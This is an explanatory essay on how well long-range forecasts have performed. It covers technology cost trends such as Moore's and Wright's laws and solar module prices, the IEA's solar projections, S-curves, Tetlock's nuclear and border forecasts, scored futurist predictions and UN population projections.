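Extending past trends appears to predict the cost of a technology much better than the growth of a country. Many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, although the rate varies enormously between technologies. Forecasters extend these trends with two simple rules, Moore's law and Wright's law.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law, in its general form, is the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year. It is named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found similar patterns in hard drives and in many products unrelated to computing.

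Wright's law links cost to experience instead of time. It states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, doubles. Wright described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. As a formula:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^ω

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated the exponent ω at −0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of cumulative output therefore multiplies the cost by 2^−0.38, or 0.77, a fall of 23 percent.

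The two laws give almost the same forecast when output grows exponentially. Cumulative output of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23 percent fall with each doubling is the same as a fall of about 11 percent a year. To tell the laws apart, researchers need technologies whose cumulative output grows unevenly. These are rare because one good or bad year has little effect on the cumulative total. If yearly output grows by 10 percent on average, and typically varies from that by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative output varies by only about 2 points.

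Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies. They assumed that the forecaster knew each industry's future production, which gave Wright's law a large advantage. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law, and the two sets of errors were usually similar in size and direction. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily erase the small lead.

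The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by subsidising it. If yearly output of solar modules stayed at its latest level for ten years, the price would still fall by about 70 percent under Moore's law, but by only about 40 percent under Wright's law, because each doubling of cumulative output would take longer than the last. A subsidy that raises output lowers costs only if Wright's law describes a cause, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that it does. Costs would also fall as output rose if lower prices led people to buy more.

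### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + noise

Here y(t) is the log of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and the noise is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the cost by 15 percent, later forecasts include that increase instead of returning to the old trend line. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the past rate of change.

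For each hindcast, Farmer and Lafond used six years of costs, which contain five yearly changes. They averaged those changes to estimate μ and extended the trend for up to 20 years. Then they moved forward a year and did it again, until they had 6,391 forecasts.

The model also predicts how large the errors should be. For a forecaster who looks h years ahead, using a record of m yearly changes:

variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

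The first term, h, comes from new shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The second, h²/m, comes from estimating the trend wrongly. A small error in the yearly rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, and a longer record reduces that error. The table uses a K of 0.15, the value for solar modules, and gives the factor by which the actual cost would typically be above or below the forecast.

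| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

In the hindcasts, errors did grow with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. With θ as that part, the formula becomes:

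variance of the error = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 fitted the errors well, but the researchers chose that value to match the errors they wanted to explain, which makes the test somewhat less impressive. Their separate estimates of θ for each technology averaged only about 0.25, which implied errors that were too small.

Longer records improved forecasts of technology costs about as much as expected if each technology's underlying rate of change stays constant, at least for records of up to 16 yearly changes. They improved forecasts of countries' growth much less. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, but few of the technologies have records long enough to check this.

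Technologies' cost trends persist more than countries' growth rates do, partly because costs fall at such different rates from one technology to another. The cost of transistors fell by about 39 percent a year and that of aluminium by about 2 percent. Over a decade, random shocks shift the average yearly change in transistor costs by about 8 percentage points, far too little to explain that gap. Countries' growth rates are much closer together, so luck explains more of the difference between them. The same is true of similar technologies. If one chemical got cheaper by 5 percent a year and another by 8 percent over a dozen years, the difference could easily be due to chance.

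### Solar, coal and nuclear power

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost 256 dollars, or about 1,910 dollars at 2013 prices. By 2013 it cost 0.82 dollars, about 2,330 times less. The price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980.

Coal has had no such trend. Farmer and Lafond report that its price, after inflation, fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and was roughly the same in 2013 as in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled. Solar and nuclear power both came into use in the late 1950s, so a forecaster who expected new technologies in general to get cheaper would have been right about solar but wrong about nuclear. Experts made that mistake with nuclear power, and for several decades they underestimated its cost in America by a factor of about three.

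From the trend up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5 percent. The error formula shows where the number comes from:

1. The record has 33 yearly changes and the horizon is 17 years, so h + h²/m = 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8.
2. With θ at 0.63 and K at 0.15, the variance of the error is 1.07, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.03.
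3. At 10 percent a year, the log of the price should fall by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which takes the price from 82 cents to about 15 cents.
4. For the price not to fall at all, the forecast would have to be wrong by 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. The chance of an error that large in that direction is 5 percent.

With θ at 0.25, the chance would be 3 percent, and without any carry-over of shocks it would be about 1 percent.

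The same calculation for 2026 gives a central forecast of 22 cents a watt at 2013 prices, with a 95 percent range from 4 cents to $1.25. Overall US prices have risen roughly 40 percent since 2013, so the table also adjusts the latest module prices for inflation.

| Market | Latest price, cents a watt | At 2013 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Exports from China, September 2026 | 10.75 | about 8 |
| Europe, October 2026 | 13.2 | about 9 |
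| United States, December 2025 | 33 | about 24 |

The Chinese price comes from Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026). The European price is for the cheapest type of module and comes from Touriño Jacobo's *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* (2026). The American price comes from S&P Global. Modules cost so much more in the United States partly because of tariffs.

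Outside America, prices fell by 15 to 17 percent a year, faster than the trend. Extrapolating the trend gave prices two to three times too high, but a forecast of no change would have been about ten times too high. The model had put the chance of a price as low as China's at about one in nine, so the result is well within its range. The fall in prices may overstate how much cheaper production has become, since manufacturers have struggled to pass rising costs on to buyers.

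The 5 percent forecast will almost certainly score well, because Chinese export prices would have to rise about tenfold in four years to reach the 2013 level by 2030. If they don't, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.05², or 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for someone who saw no trend and gave even odds. But one success isn't enough to show that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

Solar module prices have risen recently. Chinese modules cost 8.4 cents a watt in February 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025). By January 2026 they cost 11.5 cents, after rising more than 30 percent in about a month. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) links that jump to the end of a Chinese export rebate and more expensive solar cells. This could be the start of a structural break, but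 module prices also strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, and the long decline continued.

### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

Forecasts of solar power installations have a much worse record. Governments and climate researchers treat the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual World Energy Outlook as a standard reference. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a 2025 study from LUT University in Finland, compares the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer summarise it in a column for pv magazine. The IEA's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but its projections of solar power were far too low. Even in the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040, only slightly above the 593 gigawatts the world installed in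 2024.

LUT's researchers favour a fully renewable energy system and have projected about four times as much solar capacity in 2050 as that scenario, but others had found the same error earlier. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38 percent. At 38 percent a year, capacity grows 25-fold in a decade, compared with nearly sixfold at half that rate.

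The IEA also repeatedly underestimated growth in solar installations. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency's main scenario kept yearly installations flat at about the current level. Installations kept growing, so each new outlook started from a higher level, but it again projected a flat line.

In the IEA's defence, its scenarios explore what would happen under different policies and are not forecasts. The main one assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired, while others assumed stronger or weaker policies. In its *World Energy Outlook 2024*, the IEA wrote that the energy outlook "defies a single view on how the future might unfold". In Popper's terms, each scenario is a conditional prediction, and the main scenario's condition often went unmet because governments added new policies. Germany, for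 example, guaranteed high prices for solar electricity.

New policies can explain only part of the error. Greenpeace, which strongly supports solar power, also projected too little of it between 2007 and 2010. The flat line was also hard to justify even if policies stayed the same. Koomey asks why growth should stop at once under the policies that had produced it, and points out that modules would keep getting cheaper even with flat installations. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, accepts that scenarios are not forecasts but argues that they must be plausible to be useful. A scenario that misses in the same direction for many years fails that test. If the IEA attached a probability to each scenario, outsiders could score them.

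The agency has since become much more optimistic. In its 2024 outlook, it projected that solar power would quadruple by 2030 and become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033, as Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*.

Extending the past growth of solar power would have produced a large error in the other direction. Solar energy grew by 42.5 percent a year from 1983 to 2013, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that at this rate it would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. Solar still supplies only a few percent. They offered the figure as an illustration and warned that output strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

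### Which technologies are in the data

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear power. They wanted to study technologies that improve, but they used each technology's complete record to identify them. Their hindcasts therefore leave out some failed forecasts, such as those for a technology whose price fell for five years and then recovered. This survivorship bias probably makes trends look more reliable than they are.

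About three quarters of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Most of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil shock of 1973 made many raw materials more expensive. The results held up when Farmer and Lafond removed half of the technologies at random, but that check can't detect a bias that affects the whole collection. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, acknowledge that it probably has a strong sample bias because earlier researchers chose which examples to publish.

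### Saturation and S-curves

Output can't grow exponentially forever, because sooner or later most people who want a product have it. Forecasters often use an S-curve instead, in which growth is fast at first and slows as output approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve:

growth rate = k × (1 − output ÷ ceiling)

Here k is the initial growth rate. The ceiling has almost no effect on the early data, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. Suppose k is 40 percent. Output grows by 39.6 percent a year when it has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, and by 36 percent when it has reached 10 percent. To tell whether output will rise another hundredfold or only tenfold, a forecaster has to detect that difference of 3.6 points, but the growth of solar module output typically varies by about 20 points from year to year.

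In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that the usual ways of fitting S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. The bias can persist even after output has covered 30 percent of the curve. Forecasters who fit an S-curve to a young technology will therefore tend to expect saturation too early.

To improve on this, Wagenvoort collected 120 growth records from centuries of new technology. Growth was typically asymmetric, unlike a logistic curve, in which the slowdown mirrors the take-off. A curve that allows for asymmetry predicted later output better. For solar power, the method gives a median forecast of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly as much useful energy as the world now consumes from all sources. The 90 percent range is 13,000 to 470,000. The IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario had about 27,000 terawatt-hours of solar electricity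 in 2050, a third of the median but well inside the range. For wind power, the median is about 5,000, below what many climate scenarios assume.

The range for solar is so wide that it rules out little except an early end to growth. The range may still be too optimistic, because Wagenvoort kept only records that covered a complete S-curve and removed the years in which a technology was dying out. Technologies that never took off are probably missing from the data.

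If Wright's law is right, saturation would also slow the fall in cost. If cumulative output of solar modules could double only three more times, their price would fall by another 54 percent and then level off. Under Moore's law, the price would keep falling even after the market was saturated.

### Physical limits

Moore's law sets no lower limit on prices, so it must fail eventually. If solar module prices kept falling by 10 percent a year from their 2013 level, a watt would cost less than a tenth of a cent by about 2080, which is unlikely to cover the cost of the glass. Forecasters can add a minimum price, but they have to guess what it is, and the forecast depends on their guess. In a model that Creutzig and colleagues ran, solar power supplied 30 percent of the world's electricity in 2050 with a pessimistic minimum and up to 50 percent with an optimistic one.

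Physics sometimes provides a firmer basis for judging whether a trend can continue. Coal-fired power stations turn about a third of the energy in coal into electricity, and fuel makes up about 40 percent of their costs. Doubling that efficiency would be a major achievement, but it would only halve the fuel bill. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of solar modules halved about every seven and a half years.

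Further falls in the cost of solar power may be limited more by other costs than by the price of modules. The long price series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) leaves out installation and all other equipment, whose costs have fallen more slowly. If modules make up a fifth of the cost of a solar farm, even free modules would cut that cost by only 20 percent.

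## What expert forecasts of ten years and more got right and wrong

Researchers can test a cost trend on decades of published prices, as Farmer and Lafond did with thousands of hindcasts. Testing expert judgment is harder, because today's experts already know how the last thirty years turned out. Researchers have to use forecasts that experts made decades ago, and few of those experts expected to be scored.

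### Why the record is hard to read

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years and more tend to be. He concluded that we can learn little about this from past forecasting exercises.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 a group of experts predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use by some date between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. (It reached about 370.)

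Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. A 1980 report forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. Sources define city boundaries differently, and the ones Muehlhauser's contractor found had no figure for 2000 itself.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so the share of their predictions that came true doesn't show how well calibrated they were. A forecaster who is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50 percent chance, with a Brier score of 0.25, but grossly overconfident if they gave each one 90 percent, with a score of 0.41.

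Most exercises also lacked a baseline. Anyone could correctly predict that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. People who forecast sports results may score better than people who forecast new social movements only because sport is more predictable.

Muehlhauser also doubts that most forecasters had much reason to be careful. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most famous long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

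### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues avoided most of these problems, though on a very small scale. Their 25-year study began as a sideline to Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock's project on political and economic forecasts, which mostly looked one to five years ahead. Few people expected to find any skill in forecasts 25 years ahead.

Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidate countries would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, which counted only if at least one other country recognised them. The researchers left out countries such as Iceland because including them would have made the questions too easy.

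India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the answer to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions was yes, a base rate of 12 percent. The answer was also yes for 9 of the 40 border questions (23 percent), including those on the secession of South Sudan and the border change between Russia and Ukraine.

Forecasters counted as specialists if they said they had worked or published on the topic. The others were well-educated generalists. The table compares both groups' Brier scores with two baselines. One gives every change a probability of zero, and the other gives every candidate a probability equal to the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

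| Topic and horizon | No change | Base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average score of 0.034 across the three horizons, and the other forecasters 0.057. At five years the specialists only matched a forecast of no change, because just one of the events they were asked about happened in that time. At 25 years their score was half that of a forecast using the base rate.

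Specialists were better than other forecasters at distinguishing the countries that would test a weapon from those that would not. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went on to test one and 9 percent to the rest, while the others gave 52 and 13 percent. When specialists put a country's chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. In 1997, one forecaster named South Asia and North Korea as the main worries and thought North Korea was five to ten years away from a test, which came nine years later.

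On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, with average errors of 0.097 and 0.092 respectively. Both groups clearly beat the base rate at 5 and 10 years but only narrowly at 25. Their errors grew by 0.005 for each additional year ahead, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons. The number of changes doesn't explain this difference, since the base-rate forecast worsened by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics.

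Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists understand the causes of nuclear proliferation better than those of border changes. A country needs particular materials and engineering to build a bomb, and a forecaster can ask whether it has an active programme, whether its government feels threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. Nobody has an equally good list of factors for border changes. This explanation fits the view that a forecaster should rely on known causes, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

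Averaging several people's forecasts improved the scores on both topics, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. Much of the disagreement between forecasters over that period may be random error, which averaging partly cancels.

### How risk adds up over time

The study also tested whether forecasters' answers for different horizons fitted together. The arithmetic is the same as for a boom that may end in any year. With a constant yearly probability f and independent years, the chance of at least one event in T years is:

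P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in 100 years (1 − 0.99^100). People who add the yearly risks overestimate this chance at 100 percent, and people who average them underestimate it at 1 percent.

Tetlock and colleagues took each person's five-year answer and calculated what the formula implied for 10 and 25 years. For example, a five-year risk of 10 percent implies 19 percent over ten years and 41 percent over 25. People's actual answers for the longer periods differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10 percent or more raised their estimates by less than the formula implied. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

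The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show the difference. Specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5 percent over ten years and 40 percent over a hundred, which matches the formula. The others put it at 13 percent over ten years, which implies 75 percent over a hundred, but they gave 42 percent.

A low long-run answer isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. With a programme, the country has a 50 percent chance of testing a weapon in each five-year period, and without one it has no chance. The risk of a test is then 10 percent over five years but only 19 percent over 25, less than half of what the formula gives, because a country that has not tested a weapon after ten years probably has no programme. A group's average can be lower than the formula's result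 for the same reason, because it mixes people who think the yearly risk is high with others who think it is low.

### How much the 25-year study can show

Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were nuclear specialists, and as few as three specialists answered some questions. By the usual statistical test, a lead as large as the specialists' would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but the test treats 126 results as independent when they come from 42 questions at three horizons, and many of the same countries appear in both years. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, two of them in the same month.

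Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 4 percent had to put zero. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero. Forecasters also had only about an hour for the 63 nuclear estimates. Haste and rounding probably hid some skill, so they might have scored better with more time and a finer scale.

Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, which favoured the forecasters. Sceptics can fairly object that success on these questions proves little about other topics. The specialists still led, however, when the researchers counted only the difficult cases, such as the three new nuclear powers and Iran.

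The scores also depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and there was none, so their Brier scores for the first 25 years were better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

### Experts against simple extrapolation

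None of the 25-year questions concerned economic growth. The closest evidence comes from the main part of Expert Political Judgment, where experts had trouble beating base rates, including those for economic indicators, policy changes and leadership changes. They also struggled to beat experts from other fields. But they did better than random guessing, contrary to a popular summary of the project.

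Specialists' forecasts were only slightly less accurate over longer periods, mostly three to five years, than over one or two years, according to figures that Open Philanthropy collected from Tetlock's 2005 book. Their probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points over the shorter periods and about 16 over the longer ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted was already low over the shorter periods, at about 16 percent, and fell to about 13 percent over the longer ones. Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out", which suggests a larger decline than these figures show.

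These results support starting a growth forecast from a simple rule. An expert's view deserves extra weight on topics where experts have previously forecast more accurately than such a rule, but they did not do so for economic indicators.

### Predictions for the year 2000

Researchers have also scored long lists of older predictions, most of which came without probabilities. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It has 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

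In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as correct if its average rating was 2 or better, meaning it was good and had come true. About 45 percent passed. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

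Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, though he admits the passage is ambiguous. If they gave each prediction a 90 percent chance, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one even odds.

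About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggests that forecasters did better there because computing already had steady trends of rising performance and falling cost in 1967, which they could extend.

Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone in 1966 who extended the pace of earlier progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception, where the same method would have predicted too little progress. Nobody could have known from the trends alone which field would speed up.

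### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported the highest success rate, an average score of 0.76 out of 1, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a report for defence planners and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and Kott and Perconti then settled disagreements.

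Predictions about information technology did best, as they did in Kahn and Wiener's list. Predictions about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

The standard was fairly easy to meet. A technology only had to exist somewhere in the world as a tested system, a product for sale or an experimental deployment, even if no army used it widely. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions that were too vague to judge. But they made success harder by removing phrases such as "if research succeeds" from the predictions and scoring them two years early.

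A more basic problem is that the score leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster could name ten minor improvements correctly, miss the one invention that decides a war, and still score 100 percent. The list also contains some predictions that contradict each other, such as that aircraft would and would not carry laser weapons, so the 81 predictions could not all have come true.

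Kott and Perconti compare their result with two others. In 1981 a group of forecasters made 18 predictions about mental health care thirty years later, and 13 proved right. Tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time. But a 2013 study of technology forecasts found that only 14 percent of those made 11 or more years ahead came true on time, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter-range ones.

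### Do trends beat expert opinion?

After his own search, Muehlhauser commissioned a larger test from the firm behind the 14 percent figure. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The firm's analysts found enough evidence to check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

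About 35 percent succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21 percent of the time.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends with numbers | 80 | 48 percent |
| Extending trends by judgment | 37 | 41 percent |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38 percent |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30 percent |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16 percent |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

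The table's apparent support for extrapolation may reflect which reports the study used more than which method works, because the study drew on so few documents. Almost all of the expert opinions came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The numerical trend forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20 percent for a United Nations report on farming to 68 percent for a NASA report on space.

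Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18 percent, compared with 41 percent for population forecasts. That is below the estimated rate for guessing. Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beats guessing, but the test behind that claim only checks whether a method did significantly worse than guessing. Expert opinion passed with a success rate of 16 percent because the shortfall could have been due to chance. Muehlhauser is also unconvinced by the estimated rate for guessing.

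Success rates were between 33 and 36 percent at all horizons. The rule for success allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so the similar rates don't show that longer forecasts were as accurate as shorter ones.

The rule also produced some odd results. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5 percent. Most people would call that close, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Muehlhauser, who had paid for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

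*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists were no more accurate about their own field than non-specialists. Predictions about the effects of a technology were also less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This matters for economic forecasts, which depend on how an invention affects output as well as on whether it appears.

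### Were the futurists any good?

Two recent reviews of well-known futurists reached opposite conclusions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether long-range forecasts, particularly about AI, deserve to be taken seriously. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb scored only predictions from their non-fiction.

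Arb's staff and contractors judged whether each prediction had come true and how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead.

| Writer | Correct, all predictions | Correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44 percent) | 10 of 21 (48 percent) |
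| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47 percent) | 14 of 24 (58 percent) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32 percent) | 1 of 17 (6 percent) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars by 2014, but he expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor. He thinks that getting 40 to 50 percent of non-obvious predictions right is enough to show that such forecasting isn't hopeless, even if the forecasters sounded too sure of themselves.

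These percentages leave out ambiguous cases. If we count those as misses, Asimov's score falls to 35 percent and Clarke's to 40 percent. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scorers also had to judge how surprising a prediction was in 1964 while knowing what happened later.

The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions. Luu found that 10 percent of Patrick Dixon's predictions were accurate, as were 7 percent of Ray Kurzweil's and 3 percent of Michio Kaku's. Several others were too vague to score or wrote mostly about the far future. Luu disagrees with Karnofsky and argues that the overall record is bad, according to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

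Luu also describes people who did much better, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 percent, and the early leaders of Microsoft. They knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. But Luu picked them from memory because they had good records, the same error business writers make when they study only successful companies. The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect score, mostly from making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bold ones. His approach was close to the baseline of predicting no change, which shows how well that baseline can do.

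Much of the disagreement comes from which forecasters are chosen and how strictly their predictions are scored. Kurzweil, for example, has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were accurate, but Luu checked the list that an article cited for that figure and found that 7 percent were. Karnofsky cites two other projects that scored predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book. One covered predictions for 2009 and found about as many true or partly true as false. The other covered predictions for 2019 and found almost three times as many false as true.

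Both reviews also lack the stated probabilities and the baseline from the time of the forecasts that Muehlhauser asked for. A futurist who is right about one bold prediction in ten can still be useful if he gives each one a 10 percent chance. Most futurists gave no probabilities, so we can't say how overconfident they were.

Luu's explanation of Kurzweil's errors doesn't depend on the exact percentage. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year per year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries reducing early deaths, which could not continue indefinitely, and gains in the longest-lived populations were slower still. Extending the actual trend would have given a much better forecast.

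## Population, resource and income projections against outcomes

Kurzweil greatly overestimated how fast life expectancy would rise. The United Nations (UN), which publishes the standard projections of world population, has usually underestimated the rise and has also overestimated births. Even so, its forecasts of total population have been quite accurate up to forty years ahead.

### How demographers project a population

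Nearly all population forecasters use the cohort-component method, as *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) explains. They divide a country's people by age and sex, then move each group forward, typically five years at a time:

people aged 25–29 in five years = people aged 20–24 now × share who survive + net migrants

Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 20–24. If 99.5 percent of them survive and 1,500 more women of that age arrive than leave, it will have 101,000 women aged 25–29 in five years. The forecaster calculates the number of babies by multiplying the number of women at each childbearing age by an assumed birth rate.

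The first decades of a population projection are easier because most of the people have already been born. Everyone who will be 30 or older in thirty years is alive today, so the forecaster only has to estimate how many of them will die or move.

An error in the forecast birth rate affects only the youngest ages at first, but it grows once those children have children. If a forecaster expects women to have 2 children on average and they have 1.6, the forecast of births is at first 25 percent too high. A generation later the forecast also includes 25 percent too many mothers, so its forecast of births is 56 percent too high (1.25² = 1.56).

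### The United Nations' record

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a US National Research Council review of such projections, compares this with an estimate of 6.06 billion, which makes the projection 3.6 percent too high. The world had about 2.9 billion people in 1958, so a forecast of no change would have been about 52 percent too low. The UN's least accurate projection for 2000, made in 1968, was 7 percent too high.

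Projections for single countries were much less accurate. The average error was just under 5 percent at five years and grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years, reaching 17 percent at thirty. The median error at thirty years was lower, at about 12 percent, because a few very bad forecasts raise the average. Errors were larger for smaller countries, with twenty-year projections missing by 19 percent on average for those with under a million people and by 4 percent for those with 100 million or more.

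World totals are more accurate partly because countries' errors cancel, and errors within a country can cancel too. Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, found that in 41 percent of cases forecasters had expected both too many births and too many deaths. A likely reason is that when a country develops faster than expected, its birth and death rates both fall faster.

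A government planning schools or pensions cannot rely on these errors cancelling out. In fifteen-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN expected 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people aged 80 or over. Its errors for people between about 15 and 64, nearly all of whom were already born when it made the forecasts, were no more than 2 percent for the world's major regions.

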